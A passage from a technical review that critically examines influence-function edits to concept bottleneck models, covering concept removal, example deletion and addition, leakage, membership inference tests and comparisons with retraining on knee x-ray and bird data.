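Fast removal makes it practical to rank concepts by how much a model depends on them. Hu and colleagues remove each concept in turn, update the model and measure how much its performance falls. For the 112 bird concepts, retraining takes about an hour and a half per concept, or about a week in total, while the edits take about an hour altogether. Nine of the ten most important concepts found by retraining were also in the top ten found by editing, compared with about one expected by chance.

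This is a good use for an approximate method, since a developer can retrain to confirm the few concepts that seem to matter. But the ranking understates a concept's importance if another concept can replace it, as narrowing did for spurs. The bird attributes overlap heavily, with separate concepts for the colours of the back, the upperparts and the upper tail. A model may still work after losing any one of these but fail after losing all three.

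Hu and colleagues then removed between one and ten of the concepts ranked most influential, updated the model by editing or by retraining, and compared its F1 score with that of the original model. They did the same with the concepts ranked least influential.

| Bird concepts removed | Change in F1 | Gap between edit and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most influential | falls by more than 0.025 | under 0.005 |
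| Ten least influential | under 0.005 | under 0.005, and smaller than above |

Lin and colleagues report the same experiment, in which F1 fell from about 0.780 to below 0.755. The ranking clearly separates concepts that matter from concepts that don't, but the comparison with retraining is less conclusive. With a gap of 0.005 and a fall of 0.025, the edit could have missed as much as 20% of the effect. For the least influential concepts, a model with no edit would also have stayed within 0.005 of its original score.

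Random variation between runs is about as large as these gaps. When Hu and colleagues retrained after removing ten random bird concepts, F1 varied by 0.0047 around its mean. With only one retraining run per set of concepts, it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.004 comes from the edit or the random seed.

Some evidence suggests that removing concepts is harder than the other edits. Lin and colleagues corrupted 10% of the bird concepts and then removed them in ten rounds, starting each edit from the previously edited model. The edited model performed worse than the retrained one by a steady margin, which they attribute to "the hardness of the concept removal problem". When they corrupted examples instead, the two models performed almost equally well. The margin didn't grow from round to round, so accumulated error seems an unlikely cause. An error present from the first edit, such as one from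 using the wrong curvature, would fit better, but nobody has tested that explanation.

### Adding a concept

Medical models also need concepts added. Hu and colleagues give the example of obesity, which researchers recognised as a risk factor for severe COVID-19. They claim in a footnote that their method "can directly extend to concept insertion", and Lin and colleagues repeat the footnote. But the experiments in the ECBM preprint and in Lin and colleagues' main text don't add any concepts, and neither paper gives a formula for adding one.

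The extension is less direct than the footnote suggests. The natural approach is to reverse the padding by giving g a new row of zeros, adding the loss for the new concept, and taking a Newton step. Every x-ray then starts with a raw score of 0 for the new concept, or a probability of 0.5, and a single step has to turn this untrained predictor into a trained one.

If only the new row's intercept is updated, a sign that appears in 1% of x-rays has a gradient of 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 per x-ray and a curvature of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The step therefore moves the raw score from 0 to −1.96, which gives a probability of 12% instead of the correct 1%. For a sign that appears in 10% of x-rays, the same calculation gives 17%. A few more steps would fix the intercept, but the closed-form edit takes only one.

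The shared layers are a bigger difficulty. The gradient from the new concept reaches them through the new row, which is all zeros, so no gradient gets through. With the Gauss–Newton curvature that EK-FAC approximates, this first edit leaves the shared layers unchanged, whereas retraining would change the features they compute. The new concept therefore becomes a linear function of features that g learned for the old concepts. Those features may be enough if the new sign resembles the old ones, but a network trained to detect bone spurs may have discarded the information needed to recognise fluid in the joint.

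If the features stay frozen, a developer might as well fit the new row by ordinary logistic regression, with 513 parameters, and then refit f with one more column. This gives the new concept the best linear predictor that the existing features allow, without computing a Hessian for the deep network. Someone still has to label enough x-rays for the new concept, whereas removing a concept needs no new labels.

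### Pruning a weight instead

Yuksekgonul and colleagues remove concepts much more simply, by setting weights in f to zero. Their aim is instead to correct a model that relies on a misleading concept, and they judge the edit by the edited model's accuracy on new images rather than its closeness to a retrained model.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with ten scenarios. In each, one class looked different in training than in testing. In one scenario, every training image of a table also contained a dog, while no test image did. A model trained on these images learns to treat dogs as evidence for tables. The simplest edit, pruning, sets the weight of the concept "dog" for the class "table" to zero. This is narrower than removing the concept from the whole model, because other classes can still use it. A second version also scales up the remaining positive weights for "table"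 to restore the total from before pruning, so that the edit does not bias the model against that class. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on images from the test setting, which developers often do not have.

Concept removal was tested on the plain model and on a hybrid version. The hybrid adds a second predictor that uses the network's features directly to make up for what the concepts miss.

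| Accuracy over ten scenarios | Plain model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.656 | 0.657 |
| Pruned | 0.686 | 0.672 |
| Pruned and rescaled | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Fine-tuned on test setting | 0.859 | 0.861 |

Pruning alone helped a little, and rescaling brought the plain model to almost half the gain from fine-tuning. The edit needs no training data and almost no computation.

In a second experiment, 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, chose which concepts to prune. They saw the concepts with the ten most positive weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy or the reason for the shift. On average, they pruned between three and four concepts in 34 seconds. Over nine scenarios, their pruning raised accuracy on the affected class from 0.620 to 0.719, while pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 0.604. A greedy search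 with access to the test data reached 0.740, so the volunteers achieved most of the improvement available from pruning.

Removing the concept properly, by retraining without it, would probably not have been better for this purpose. The training images of tables still contain dogs, and the other concepts still include things that go with dogs. Retraining f would shift weight onto those concepts, just as removing spurs raised the weight on narrowing from 1 to 1.8. Pruning leaves the other weights unchanged. Rescaling increases them, but in proportion to their size, not their correlation with the dog. In the knee example, rescaling would raise the weight on narrowing to 2 whatever the correlation, while retraining would leave it at 1 if spurs and narrowing were uncorrelated.

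Whether closeness to the retrained model is a good standard for an edit depends on why the developer is removing the concept. If the concept is redundant or poorly annotated, the developer wants the remaining concepts to compensate for its loss, so the retrained model is the right one to imitate. If the concept is spurious or discriminatory, the developer wants to prevent that compensation, and an edit that perfectly imitated retraining would reproduce it.

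### Information that stays behind

In the knee example, the narrowing score alone predicts 64% of the variance in spurs. This correlation comes from the disease itself and would also be present in perfect annotations. A trained g can add to it through leakage, where the score for a concept carries more information about the label, or about other concepts, than the concept's true value does.

A concept label for narrowing might record only whether it is present, but the score is a continuous number. The difference between 0.71 and 0.74 means little to a doctor but may depend on whether g also detected a spur near the joint. Since f receives the exact score, it can learn to use that difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in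 its score for "young".

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits the observation of leakage to two 2021 papers, one by Mahinpei and colleagues and one by Margeloiu and colleagues. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez followed in 2022 with *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, both 2021 papers studied models that learn concepts and labels together, where training directly rewards the concept predictor g for encoding extra useful information in its scores. Sequential training removes that reward because g is trained without the final labels, but the score for one concept can still reflect another.

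*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines two scores that separate these effects. Concept–task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the final label, compared with the true concept. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for several designs:

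| Design | Concept–task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |

A model without leakage would score zero on both. The ordinary CBM leaks the least of the three, about half as much as the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. (A fourth design scores almost zero. It is also abbreviated ECBM, but unlike Hu and colleagues' method, it predicts the label from the image.) These figures come from a single training run of each model on a benchmark, so they show that an ordinary CBM can leak, but not how much a knee model would.

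Interconcept leakage is the more relevant of the two for removing a concept. If the scores for the other nine concepts contain information about bone spurs, f can reconstruct part of the spur score after the concept is removed. Retraining does not prevent this, since a retrained g can leak too. The edited and retrained models could make the same predictions on every input while both still used information about spurs.

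F1 scores would not reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance. It measures leakage by comparing how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the label, starting with the concepts that should be least relevant. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the result also depends on which classifier makes the predictions. In their experiments, mostly on synthetic data, the boosted-tree method XGBoost was the most reliable.

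Some models make it even easier for a removed concept to keep influencing predictions. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes side channels that let f use the input without going through the concepts. Its examples include designs by Yuksekgonul and colleagues and by Havasi and colleagues. The hybrid model in the pruning experiment has such a channel. Its accuracy rose by 0.058 after pruning and rescaling, compared with 0.093 for the plain model, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the second predictor still held information about the pruned concept. The evidence for this is modest, because the accuracies had standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04 and the two models gained almost the same amount when volunteers chose the concepts.

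A direct test is to hide the removed concept's labels from the model and then try to recover them. One classifier predicts bone spurs from the edited model's other nine scores, and a second does the same with the retrained model's scores. If both are equally accurate, the edit has matched retraining in this respect. A third classifier, given the true labels of the nine concepts, shows how much of that accuracy comes from the disease itself, and higher accuracy than this from either model's scores suggests leakage.

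The remedy depends on the source. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before f uses it, as hard concept bottleneck models do, removes the fine differences that carry much of the leakage, but it does not affect correlations between concepts. If joint narrowing is a close substitute for a concept the model must not use, the developer has to remove joint narrowing as well, or constrain f so that its predictions no longer vary with the forbidden concept.

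## Deleting and adding training examples

When a patient withdraws from the study, the developer has to delete the whole record: the x-ray, its ten concept labels and its grade. The model keeps the same number of parameters, so this edit needs no padding. But because the record helped to train both g and f, deleting it removes a training example from f and also changes the concept scores that g gives the remaining records.

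### Deleting examples from the concept predictor

For g, Hu and colleagues use the basic deletion formula in their Theorem 4.7:

edited g = g + H_g⁻¹ Σ ∇L_C(deleted example)

L_C is the concept loss of one example, added up over its concepts, and the sum in the formula runs over the deleted examples. H_g is the Hessian of the original loss, which still includes the curvature from the deleted examples, so the edit tends to be too small, as it was when we removed the 9 from the three numbers.

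The predicted probability p cancelled out when we corrected a concept label, but it stays in a deletion, where each concept contributes (p − c)∇s to the gradient. An x-ray that g already fits closely has a tiny gradient, so we estimate that deleting it barely changes g. This estimate is right if g would give the x-ray the same scores without having trained on it, but it can be badly wrong if g has memorised the x-ray, as we discuss below.

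The formula also requires the records being deleted, because it uses their gradients. If they have already been erased, the developer can compute the sum of their gradients from the retained examples, which takes a pass through the rest of the dataset. This works because all the gradients sum to zero at the end of training, so the sum for the deleted examples is minus the sum for the retained ones.

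Some bad examples need to be deleted only from f's training data. Lin and colleagues corrupted the species labels of 10% of the bird images, trained a model, and then deleted those images. In sequential training, g never uses the species labels, so the corruption could only have harmed f. Deleting the images only from f's training data would have preserved a tenth of g's training data, whose concept labels were intact.

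### Two changes to the label predictor

Hu and colleagues split the change in f into two steps. They imagine an intermediate label predictor, trained on the retained examples but with the old concept scores. The first step, A, estimates the move from the original f to this intermediate one, and the second, B, accounts for the new concept scores:

A = H_f⁻¹ Σ ∇L_Y(old scores; f), summed over the deleted examples

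f* = f + A

B = −H*⁻¹ Σ [∇L_Y(new scores; f*) − ∇L_Y(old scores; f*)], summed over the retained examples

edited f = f + A + B

H* is the Hessian for the retained examples at f*, again computed with the old scores. Like the formula for corrected labels, B can therefore be inaccurate when the scores change a lot.

A small example shows why the split is useful. As before, g multiplies the input by w, f multiplies the concept score by v, and both use half the squared error. There are 25 training examples:

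| Number of examples | Input | Concept label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 (to be deleted) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training gives w = 60/64 = 0.9375 and v = 1. Retraining without the bad example gives w = 1 and leaves v at 1, because two changes to v cancel out. Fitting f to the remaining targets with the old concept scores, which are 6.25% too low, would raise v to 1.067. Retraining g corrects the scores and brings v back to 1.

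The next table compares these values with the estimates. Its last column uses A with the opposite sign, for reasons explained below.

| Quantity | Retraining | Edit with A and B | Edit with A reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept weight w | 1 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Label weight v after the first step | 1.067 | 1.063 | 0.938 |
| Label weight v after the second step | 1 | 0.992 | 0.883 |
| Prediction for an input of 1 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.880 |

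The original model predicts 0.9375 for an input of 1, so the edit removes about four fifths of the error. The edit moves the concept weight 94% of the way to its correct value, because the deleted example contributes one sixteenth of the curvature. The figure would be 96% if the example's share of the curvature matched its share of the data, which is one in 25.

B keeps the error in A. If A were exact, f* would be the optimum for the old scores and the second gradient in B would sum to zero. Because A is an estimate, some gradient is left over, and B subtracts it. Using only the first gradient in B would give v = 0.996 instead of 0.992.

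Refitting f on the retained examples makes both terms unnecessary, as it did for the other edits. In the example, this gives v = 1.004, which makes up for the small error in w, and every prediction is correct.

### The sign of A

Theorem 4.8 of the preprint by Hu and colleagues defines A differently, with a plus sign in front of the inverse Hessian and a sum over the retained examples. The gradients of the retained examples sum to the negative of the sum for the deleted examples, so this A points away from the retrained model.

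In the three-number example, the retained numbers 2 and 4 have gradients of 3 and 1 at the mean of 5, so the printed formula gives 5 + 4/3 = 6.33 instead of 3.67.

Both of the preprint's deletion algorithms repeat the reversed formula, but its appendix derives A as a sum over the deleted examples, and Lin and colleagues state it that way in their theorem. The conference version by Hu and colleagues also sums over the retained examples, which is correct only if the sum has a minus sign in front.

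The last column of the table shows that with the sign reversed, the edited model predicts 0.880 instead of 1, which is worse than the unedited model's 0.9375. B can't correct this error because it subtracts the gradient that would reveal it. If B had contained only the first gradient, v would have ended at 1.012 despite the bad start.

The preprint's EK-FAC algorithm for deletion also mistakenly updates g with the formula for correcting concept labels, so a program that followed it literally would not delete anything from g. Hu and colleagues have published their code, which may differ from the printed algorithms. Anyone writing a new implementation can check the sign of A by refitting f on the retained examples with the old scores and seeing whether A moves f towards the refitted model.

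### Adding examples

New x-rays arrive as well as leave. For these, Lin and colleagues reverse the signs:

edited g = g − H_g⁻¹ Σ ∇L_C(new example)

A = −H_f⁻¹ Σ ∇L_Y(old scores; f), summed over the new examples

B has the same form as for deletion, but its sum includes both the old and new examples. In A, the "old scores" of a new x-ray are the scores the original g gives it.

Adding an example also reverses the error, so the formula overshoots. Suppose we start with the numbers 2 and 4, whose mean is 3, and add a 9. The gradient for the 9 is 3 − 9 = −6 and the old Hessian is 2, so the formula gives 3 + 6/2 = 6, while the true mean is 5. The step is too long because the old Hessian doesn't include the curvature of the new number. If we add m numbers to n, the formula moves the mean 1 + m/n times as far as it should.

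Lin and colleagues call this a Newton-step update, but here we call it an influence function, because a Newton step would use the Hessian that includes the new data. For the three numbers, that Hessian is 3, and the Newton step gives 3 + 6/3 = 5 exactly.

Overshooting can do more harm than falling short. Suppose a weight depends on a rare sign that appears in 50 x-rays. Deleting 40 of them with the influence function moves the weight only about a fifth of the way to its retrained value, but that is still closer than before. If the model had trained on only ten of them and the other 40 were added later, the formula would move the weight about five times as far as it should. Any step more than twice the right length leaves the model further from the retrained one than no edit would.

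Lin and colleagues propose adding data partly to "address under-representation", where the old curvature is lowest and overshooting is most likely. In their experiment, they held out a random 10% of the training data, trained on the rest, then added the 10% back and compared F1 scores with retraining, as for the other edits. This does not test under-representation, because randomly chosen examples resemble the data the model already has. For a simple mean, the step would be only 11% too long. A harder test would hold out most of the x-rays that show one rare sign.

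The saving in computation is also smaller for f than for g. The developer can compute H_g once, store it and reuse it for each new batch, so updating g requires only the new examples. Lin and colleagues present this as a way to avoid reprocessing all the historical data. But computing B also requires the edited g's scores for every old x-ray, as the formula for corrected labels did.

### Undoing examples or removing a behaviour

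Whether a deletion has worked depends on its goal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two goals that researchers usually call by the same name in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Untraining removes the effect of having trained on particular examples (the forget set), and is judged against a model retrained without those examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole behaviour that the forget set illustrates, so the standard is a model retrained without *any* example of that behaviour.

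They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes, in which the forget set is two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it learned from many other circles, but not the star, because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars.

The deletion formulas for concept models aim at untraining, which means removing the effect of particular training examples. This suits a patient who withdraws, because the request covers one record and not everything the model has learned about arthritis. It may not suit poisoned data, which Hu and colleagues also give as a reason for deletion. Suppose someone has planted 200 x-rays in which a small mark goes with a severe grade, and the developer has found and deleted 20 of them. The model can still learn the false rule from the other 180. Retraining without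 the 20 would therefore fail, and so would an edit that matched retraining perfectly. Untraining the forget set removes the behaviour only if the set contains every example of it, so the developer first has to find the other 180.

After untraining, a model may still get the deleted examples right. If a model retrained without a withdrawn patient's x-ray would grade it correctly, the edited model should too.

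The usual formal definition of untraining, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from work by Neel and colleagues (2021), compares two probability distributions. One is over the models that retraining might produce with different random seeds, and the other is over the models that training followed by an edit might produce. For every set R of possible models,

Pr(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(edited model in R) + δ

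and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match.

For example, let R be the set of models that an auditor would flag as still containing a patient's record. If the auditor's test wrongly flags 1% of retrained models, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 it can flag at most 1.1% of edited models, whatever the test is. Certified removal methods try to prove a bound of this kind, while Hu and colleagues test their deletions by attacking the edited model.

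### A membership inference attack on the bird model

An attacker can use a membership inference attack to infer whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. For instance, an attacker can query the model with a patient's x-ray and judge whether the output is more likely to come from a model trained on that x-ray or from one that wasn't. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, finding that the x-ray was in the training data reveals the patient's diagnosis.

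Hu and colleagues attacked the bird model with a method called RMIA, which compares two hypotheses about a pair of images, x and z. The first is that the model was trained on x but not z, and the second is that it was trained on z but not x. For each hypothesis, normal distributions describe the outputs expected on the two images. The score for x is the likelihood of the actual outputs under the first hypothesis divided by their likelihood under the second. A higher score is stronger evidence that x was in the training data.

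They scored 200 training images and 200 test images, deleted the training images from the model with their edit, and scored them again.

| Images | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 200 training images, before deletion | 0.0635 |
| The same 200 images, after deletion | 0.0521 |
| 200 test images | 0.0495 |

The edit reduced the gap between the training and test images from 0.0140 to 0.0026, or by about 81% (79% on a logarithmic scale, which is more natural for ratios). Lin and colleagues report the same scores and conclude that the method "successfully 'sanitizes' the model" and satisfies the unlearning requirement.

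The scores are hard to interpret on their own, and only the differences between groups are informative. Images that were in the training set have an average score of 0.06, which as a likelihood ratio would be strong evidence against membership. Hu and colleagues also describe the score as the model's confidence that an image is a member, but 6% would be low for images that were members.

The more serious gap is that neither paper's account of the attack includes a model retrained without the 200 images. The test images are a substitute for that control, but they show different birds. If the 200 deleted images are slightly easier than the test images, a retrained model might give them a mean score of 0.0521, and the edit would have matched retraining. If the retrained score were 0.055, the edit would have gone too far. The 81% figure measures how far the edit moved the mean score towards that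 of the test images, which may differ from the score retraining would give.

The retained training images would be a second useful control, because an edit that damaged the model's fit to all its training data would also lower the scores of the 200 deleted images. If the retained images' mean score stayed at about 0.0635 while the deleted images' mean fell, the drop would be due to the deletion.

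### What an average can hide

The mean of 0.0521 is consistent with very different results for individual images. Each of the 200 could have moved four fifths of the way to the test mean, or 162 could have reached it while 38 did not change. If the images were patients' records, the second case would be a failure for 38 people.

Some training examples affect a model much more than others. Triantafillou and colleagues give Feldman's (2020) definition of memorisation, in which an example's score is the probability that a model trained with it predicts its label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. If a training image of a cat is labelled "chair", a model may learn to answer "chair" for that image, but no model would do so without having trained on it. The score is then close to 1. For an ordinary cat labelled "cat", the score is close to 0, because a model can learn to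 label it from the other cat images.

Models memorise atypical and mislabelled examples the most, so deleting these examples leaves the most memorisation to undo. A random sample of 200 bird images may contain few of them, especially because the majority vote gives every crow the same concept labels. About half of the bird images are for training, so deleting one crow leaves up to about 29 others with identical labels. In the knee data, each x-ray has its own concept labels, and some are unusual combinations that g could memorise. The knee model would therefore be a better test of privacy.

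The influence function can also be least accurate for memorised examples. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one x-ray shows a rare implant, and that one weight in g affects the bone spur score only on that x-ray. The x-ray is labelled as having a spur. Training raises the weight to fit this label, while a small penalty of (δ/2) times the weight squared pulls it back towards zero. Suppose the two balance when the raw score is 6.9, a probability of 99.9%.

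If we retrain without the x-ray, only the penalty acts on the weight. The raw score falls to 0 and the probability to 50%. The influence function gives a very different answer:

- The gradient of the deleted loss is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001.
- The curvature is 0.000999 from the x-ray itself plus 0.000145 from the penalty.
- The raw score therefore changes by −0.001/0.001144 = −0.87, from 6.9 to 6.0.

The edited model still gives the spur a probability of 99.8%. Nearly nine tenths of the curvature comes from the x-ray we want to delete, so the influence function makes only an eighth of the right change. A Newton step leaves out that x-ray's curvature and gives exactly 0. Extra damping would make the influence function's step even shorter.

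An ordinary x-ray shares its features with thousands of others, so neither retraining nor the edit changes its score much. An average over mostly ordinary examples can therefore look good even if the method fails on every memorised one. A stricter test would delete the examples with the highest memorisation scores and report how many the attack still identifies as training data at a low false-positive rate.

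The strength of the attack matters too. Suppose the simplest attacker calls an image a member if the model's confidence is above 95%. A difficult x-ray might get 60% from models that never trained on it and 90% from the original model. If an edit lowers this to 85%, the attacker concludes that it is not a member. A better attacker, who knows that models without this x-ray give about 60%, would still detect it. Triantafillou and colleagues point to four papers that propose more rigorous evaluations for untraining, including one by Hayes and colleagues (2024).

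### Why the parameters can't prove a deletion

Even an auditor with full access to the edited model can't confirm a deletion by inspecting its parameters, because different datasets can give the same parameters. For example, a model that consists only of the mean of its training data is 3 whether the data are 2 and 4 or 2, 3 and 4. If the person who contributed the 3 asks for its deletion, the correct result is the model the developer already has, so the auditor can't tell whether the developer deleted the record or ignored the request.

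A large distance between the edited model and one retrained model does not prove that the deleted record still influences the edited model, since two models retrained without that record can be just as far apart.

Evidence of deletion must therefore show how the developer produced the model. After full retraining, the auditor can check the list of training examples and, with the code and random seeds, repeat all or part of the run. Repeating an influence-function edit is much quicker, but it requires the original model and the deleted record (or the gradient computed from it), which a privacy request may require the developer to destroy. Even if the auditor could repeat the edit, this would show only that the developer applied the formula. For the x-ray with the implant, the auditor would reproduce the edit exactly, and the resulting model would still retain information about the spur.

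## Published comparisons of edited and retrained concept models

The main evidence that edited concept models resemble retrained ones comes from their scores. Hu and colleagues compared the F1 scores of edited and retrained models' final labels for all three kinds of edit. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on more data and included newly added examples.

### Datasets and edits

Besides the knee x-rays (OAI) and the birds (CUB), the experiments use faces (CelebA) and skin lesions (Derm7pt). CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Eight of these are the labels to predict, and the other 32 are the concepts. Derm7pt contains 1,011 images. Its seven concepts are criteria dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil, and its label is whether the lesion is a melanoma.

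The researchers chose what to edit at random. They changed one concept label per example in 3% of the examples, or deleted 3% of the examples, and repeated each test ten times. To test concept removal, they removed one concept from the knee model or ten from the bird model, and repeated each test five times.

### Scores after each kind of edit

The next table gives Hu and colleagues' F1 scores for retraining, for CBM-IF (which uses the Hessian directly) and for ECBM (which uses EK-FAC).

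| Edit | Data | Retrained | CBM-IF | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concept labels | Knees | 0.8825 ± 0.0054 | 0.8639 ± 0.0033 | 0.8808 ± 0.0039 |
| Correct concept labels | Birds | 0.7971 ± 0.0066 | 0.7699 ± 0.0035 | 0.7963 ± 0.0050 |
| Remove concepts | Knees | 0.8448 ± 0.0191 | 0.8214 ± 0.0071 | 0.8403 ± 0.0090 |
| Remove concepts | Birds | 0.7811 ± 0.0047 | 0.7579 ± 0.0065 | 0.7787 ± 0.0058 |
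| Delete examples | Knees | 0.8811 ± 0.0065 | 0.8472 ± 0.0046 | 0.8797 ± 0.0038 |
| Delete examples | Birds | 0.7838 ± 0.0051 | 0.7623 ± 0.0031 | 0.7827 ± 0.0088 |

ECBM is within 0.0045 of retraining in every row, while CBM-IF is between 0.019 and 0.034 lower.

The differences between ECBM and retraining are too small to measure with this number of repetitions. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference of 0.0017 for corrected knee labels has a standard error of about 0.002, so the true difference could be zero or 0.005.

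Lin and colleagues list the same scores for retraining, to the fourth decimal place, but slightly different scores for the edits. Most of the edit scores changed by 0.001 or less, but for corrected bird labels the edited model's score fell from 0.7963 to 0.7918, which widened its gap from retraining from 0.0008 to 0.0053. Their text still quotes the old score. For deleted bird images, the edited model now scored slightly higher than the retrained one. Neither change means much, given how widely the scores vary.

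Their results for adding back the held-out 10% of the training data look similar:

| Data | Retrained on all examples | Edited to add 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Knees | 0.8801 ± 0.0058 | 0.8806 ± 0.0030 |
| Birds | 0.7987 ± 0.0071 | 0.7967 ± 0.0080 |
| Faces | 0.3830 ± 0.0285 | 0.3817 ± 0.0340 |
| Skin | 0.7850 ± 0.0068 | 0.7831 ± 0.0078 |

A single run on the face data isn't enough to tell good edits from bad ones. After label corrections, even CBM-IF scored only 0.023 below retraining, less than one standard deviation of the retrained scores.

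### Running times

Editing is much faster than retraining. Lin and colleagues report these times, in minutes, for retraining and for the EK-FAC version of each edit:

| Edit | Knees, retraining | Knees, editing | Birds, retraining | Birds, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concept labels | 297.77 | 2.36 | 85.56 | 0.65 |
| Remove concepts | 258.84 | 2.29 | 87.21 | 0.51 |
| Delete examples | 319.37 | 2.42 | 86.20 | 0.60 |
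| Add examples | 323.83 | 2.51 | 87.93 | 0.63 |

Every edit took less than 1% of the retraining time. CBM-IF was slower than EK-FAC, taking 4.58 minutes for the knee labels.

Hu and colleagues write that their method takes "approximately 22-30%" of the time retraining takes. That range fits an earlier version of their preprint, in which correcting the knee labels took 8.29 seconds, 26% of the 31.44 seconds that retraining took. They updated the times in the later version but not the percentage. Lin and colleagues' remark that editing is "more than 3×" faster also seems to come from the earlier times.

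The two sets of times can't come from the same runs. Between versions, the retraining time for the knee labels became 568 times as long and the editing time 17 times as long, while the F1 scores stayed the same. The longer times are more believable. To retrain in 31 seconds, the graphics card would have to process about 1,200 x-rays per second even in a single pass over the data, and training a deep network usually takes many passes. But a developer choosing between editing and retraining should time both on their own model, because a fourfold saving may not justify the approximation.

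### The missing unedited model

Neither paper's main table includes the unedited model's score, so an edit that changed nothing might have scored just as well.

In the test on corrected bird labels, the edit changed about one concept label in 3,700. In a separate experiment, described below, flipping one label in ten lowered accuracy by less than 0.023. If the effect is roughly proportional to the number of labels changed, the smaller edit should change accuracy by less than 0.0001. The retrained models' F1 scores varied by 0.0066, so this test could not distinguish a perfect edit from no edit.

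The knee results give a more direct estimate of the unedited model's score. The retrained model in the addition test was trained on the full dataset, as was the original model in the deletion test, and it scored 0.8801. In the deletion test, retraining without 3% of the x-rays gave 0.8811 and ECBM gave 0.8797, so leaving the model unedited would have come about as close to the retrained score as editing it did.

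Removing a knee concept is a better test because it produces a real change in the retrained model's F1, which fell by about 0.035, from about 0.880 to 0.8448. ECBM lowered F1 slightly too far, to 0.8403. The comparison should also include the simpler method from the section on removing concepts, which drops the concept and refits f.

The same reasoning fails for the bird data because the papers imply two different F1 scores for the unedited model. The model trained on all the data scored 0.7987 in the addition test, but the unedited model scored about 0.780 in the concept-ranking experiment. Retraining without ten random concepts gave 0.7811, and ECBM gave 0.7787. If the original model scored 0.7987, retraining lowered F1 by about 0.018 and ECBM lowered it by 0.020, so the edit reproduced a real drop but slightly overshot it, as it did for the knee data. If the original model scored 0.780,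 retraining hardly changed the score, and the unedited model was slightly closer to the retrained one than ECBM was. Only the unedited model's score from the same runs could show which is right.

### Comparing individual predictions

Even if the missing row were included, F1 would not show which patients' predictions had changed. Suppose retraining on corrected labels changes the grades of 40 out of 7,000 test x-rays, 25 from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. Accuracy would rise by only 0.0014, so an edit that changed no grades would score about as close to the retrained model as ECBM did after deleting x-rays.

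A new random seed might change several hundred grades even if the data stay the same. Comparing the predictions for each patient would then not show which 40 changes were due to the correction.

Averaging over seeds can separate the correction's effect from random variation between training runs. The developer would train perhaps ten models on the original data and ten on the corrected data, then average each group's predicted probabilities for every test x-ray. The difference between the two averages estimates how the correction changes the probability for that x-ray, with much less noise than a single pair of models would give. The developer can then check whether the edit moved the same patients' probabilities in the same direction and by a similar amount. An edit that does nothing would leave every probability unchanged, so it could no longer pass by default.

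The same comparison should cover the concept scores, since f can hide errors in g. The comparison takes twenty retraining runs for one edit, or about four days for the knee model at five hours a run. That is too long for routine use, but reasonable for validating a method that developers will apply many times.

### Why the approximate Hessian scores higher

In every row of the main table, CBM-IF is further from retraining than ECBM is, although it should be closer because ECBM's use of EK-FAC adds further approximations. CBM-IF even seems to damage the model. With 3% of the knee x-rays deleted, it scored 0.8472, while the retrained model and, by estimate, the unedited model both scored about 0.88.

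Hu and colleagues suggest that the Hessian is ill-conditioned, with much smaller curvature in some directions than in others. The edit divides by the curvature, so a small error in the gradient can become a large error in the parameters. For example, if a direction's curvature is 0.0001 and the gradient is wrong by 0.001, the edit is off by 10 units. Adding damping of 0.1 to the curvature reduces this error to about 0.01. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that EK-FAC stabilises the inversion and gives "a more accurate update direction".

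This plausibly explains why CBM-IF does badly, but it isn't evidence that ECBM's step is accurate. Damping also shrinks the correct part of the edit, as it did in the three-number example, and a heavily damped edit may barely change the model. When the edit is small and random, even a nearly unchanged model scores close to a retrained one.

The two explanations are compatible: ill-conditioning could make CBM-IF harmful while damping makes ECBM nearly inactive. Several tests would show how much each contributes:

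- Give CBM-IF the same damping as ECBM. If the scores become equal, the advantage came from damping and not from EK-FAC.
- Increase the damping step by step. As it grows, the edited model approaches the unedited one. If the match with retraining keeps improving all the way, the edit contributes nothing useful.
- Compare the size of the edit's effect on the concept scores with the average effect of retraining.

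CBM-IF can't have stored the full Hessian of a ResNet-18, which would take up about 500 terabytes, because an RTX 3090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. A program can avoid storing the matrix by solving for the edit iteratively or by editing only the last layer. If CBM-IF used an iterative solver and stopped it early, the resulting error could also explain some of its poor results.

### Cleaning up deliberate noise

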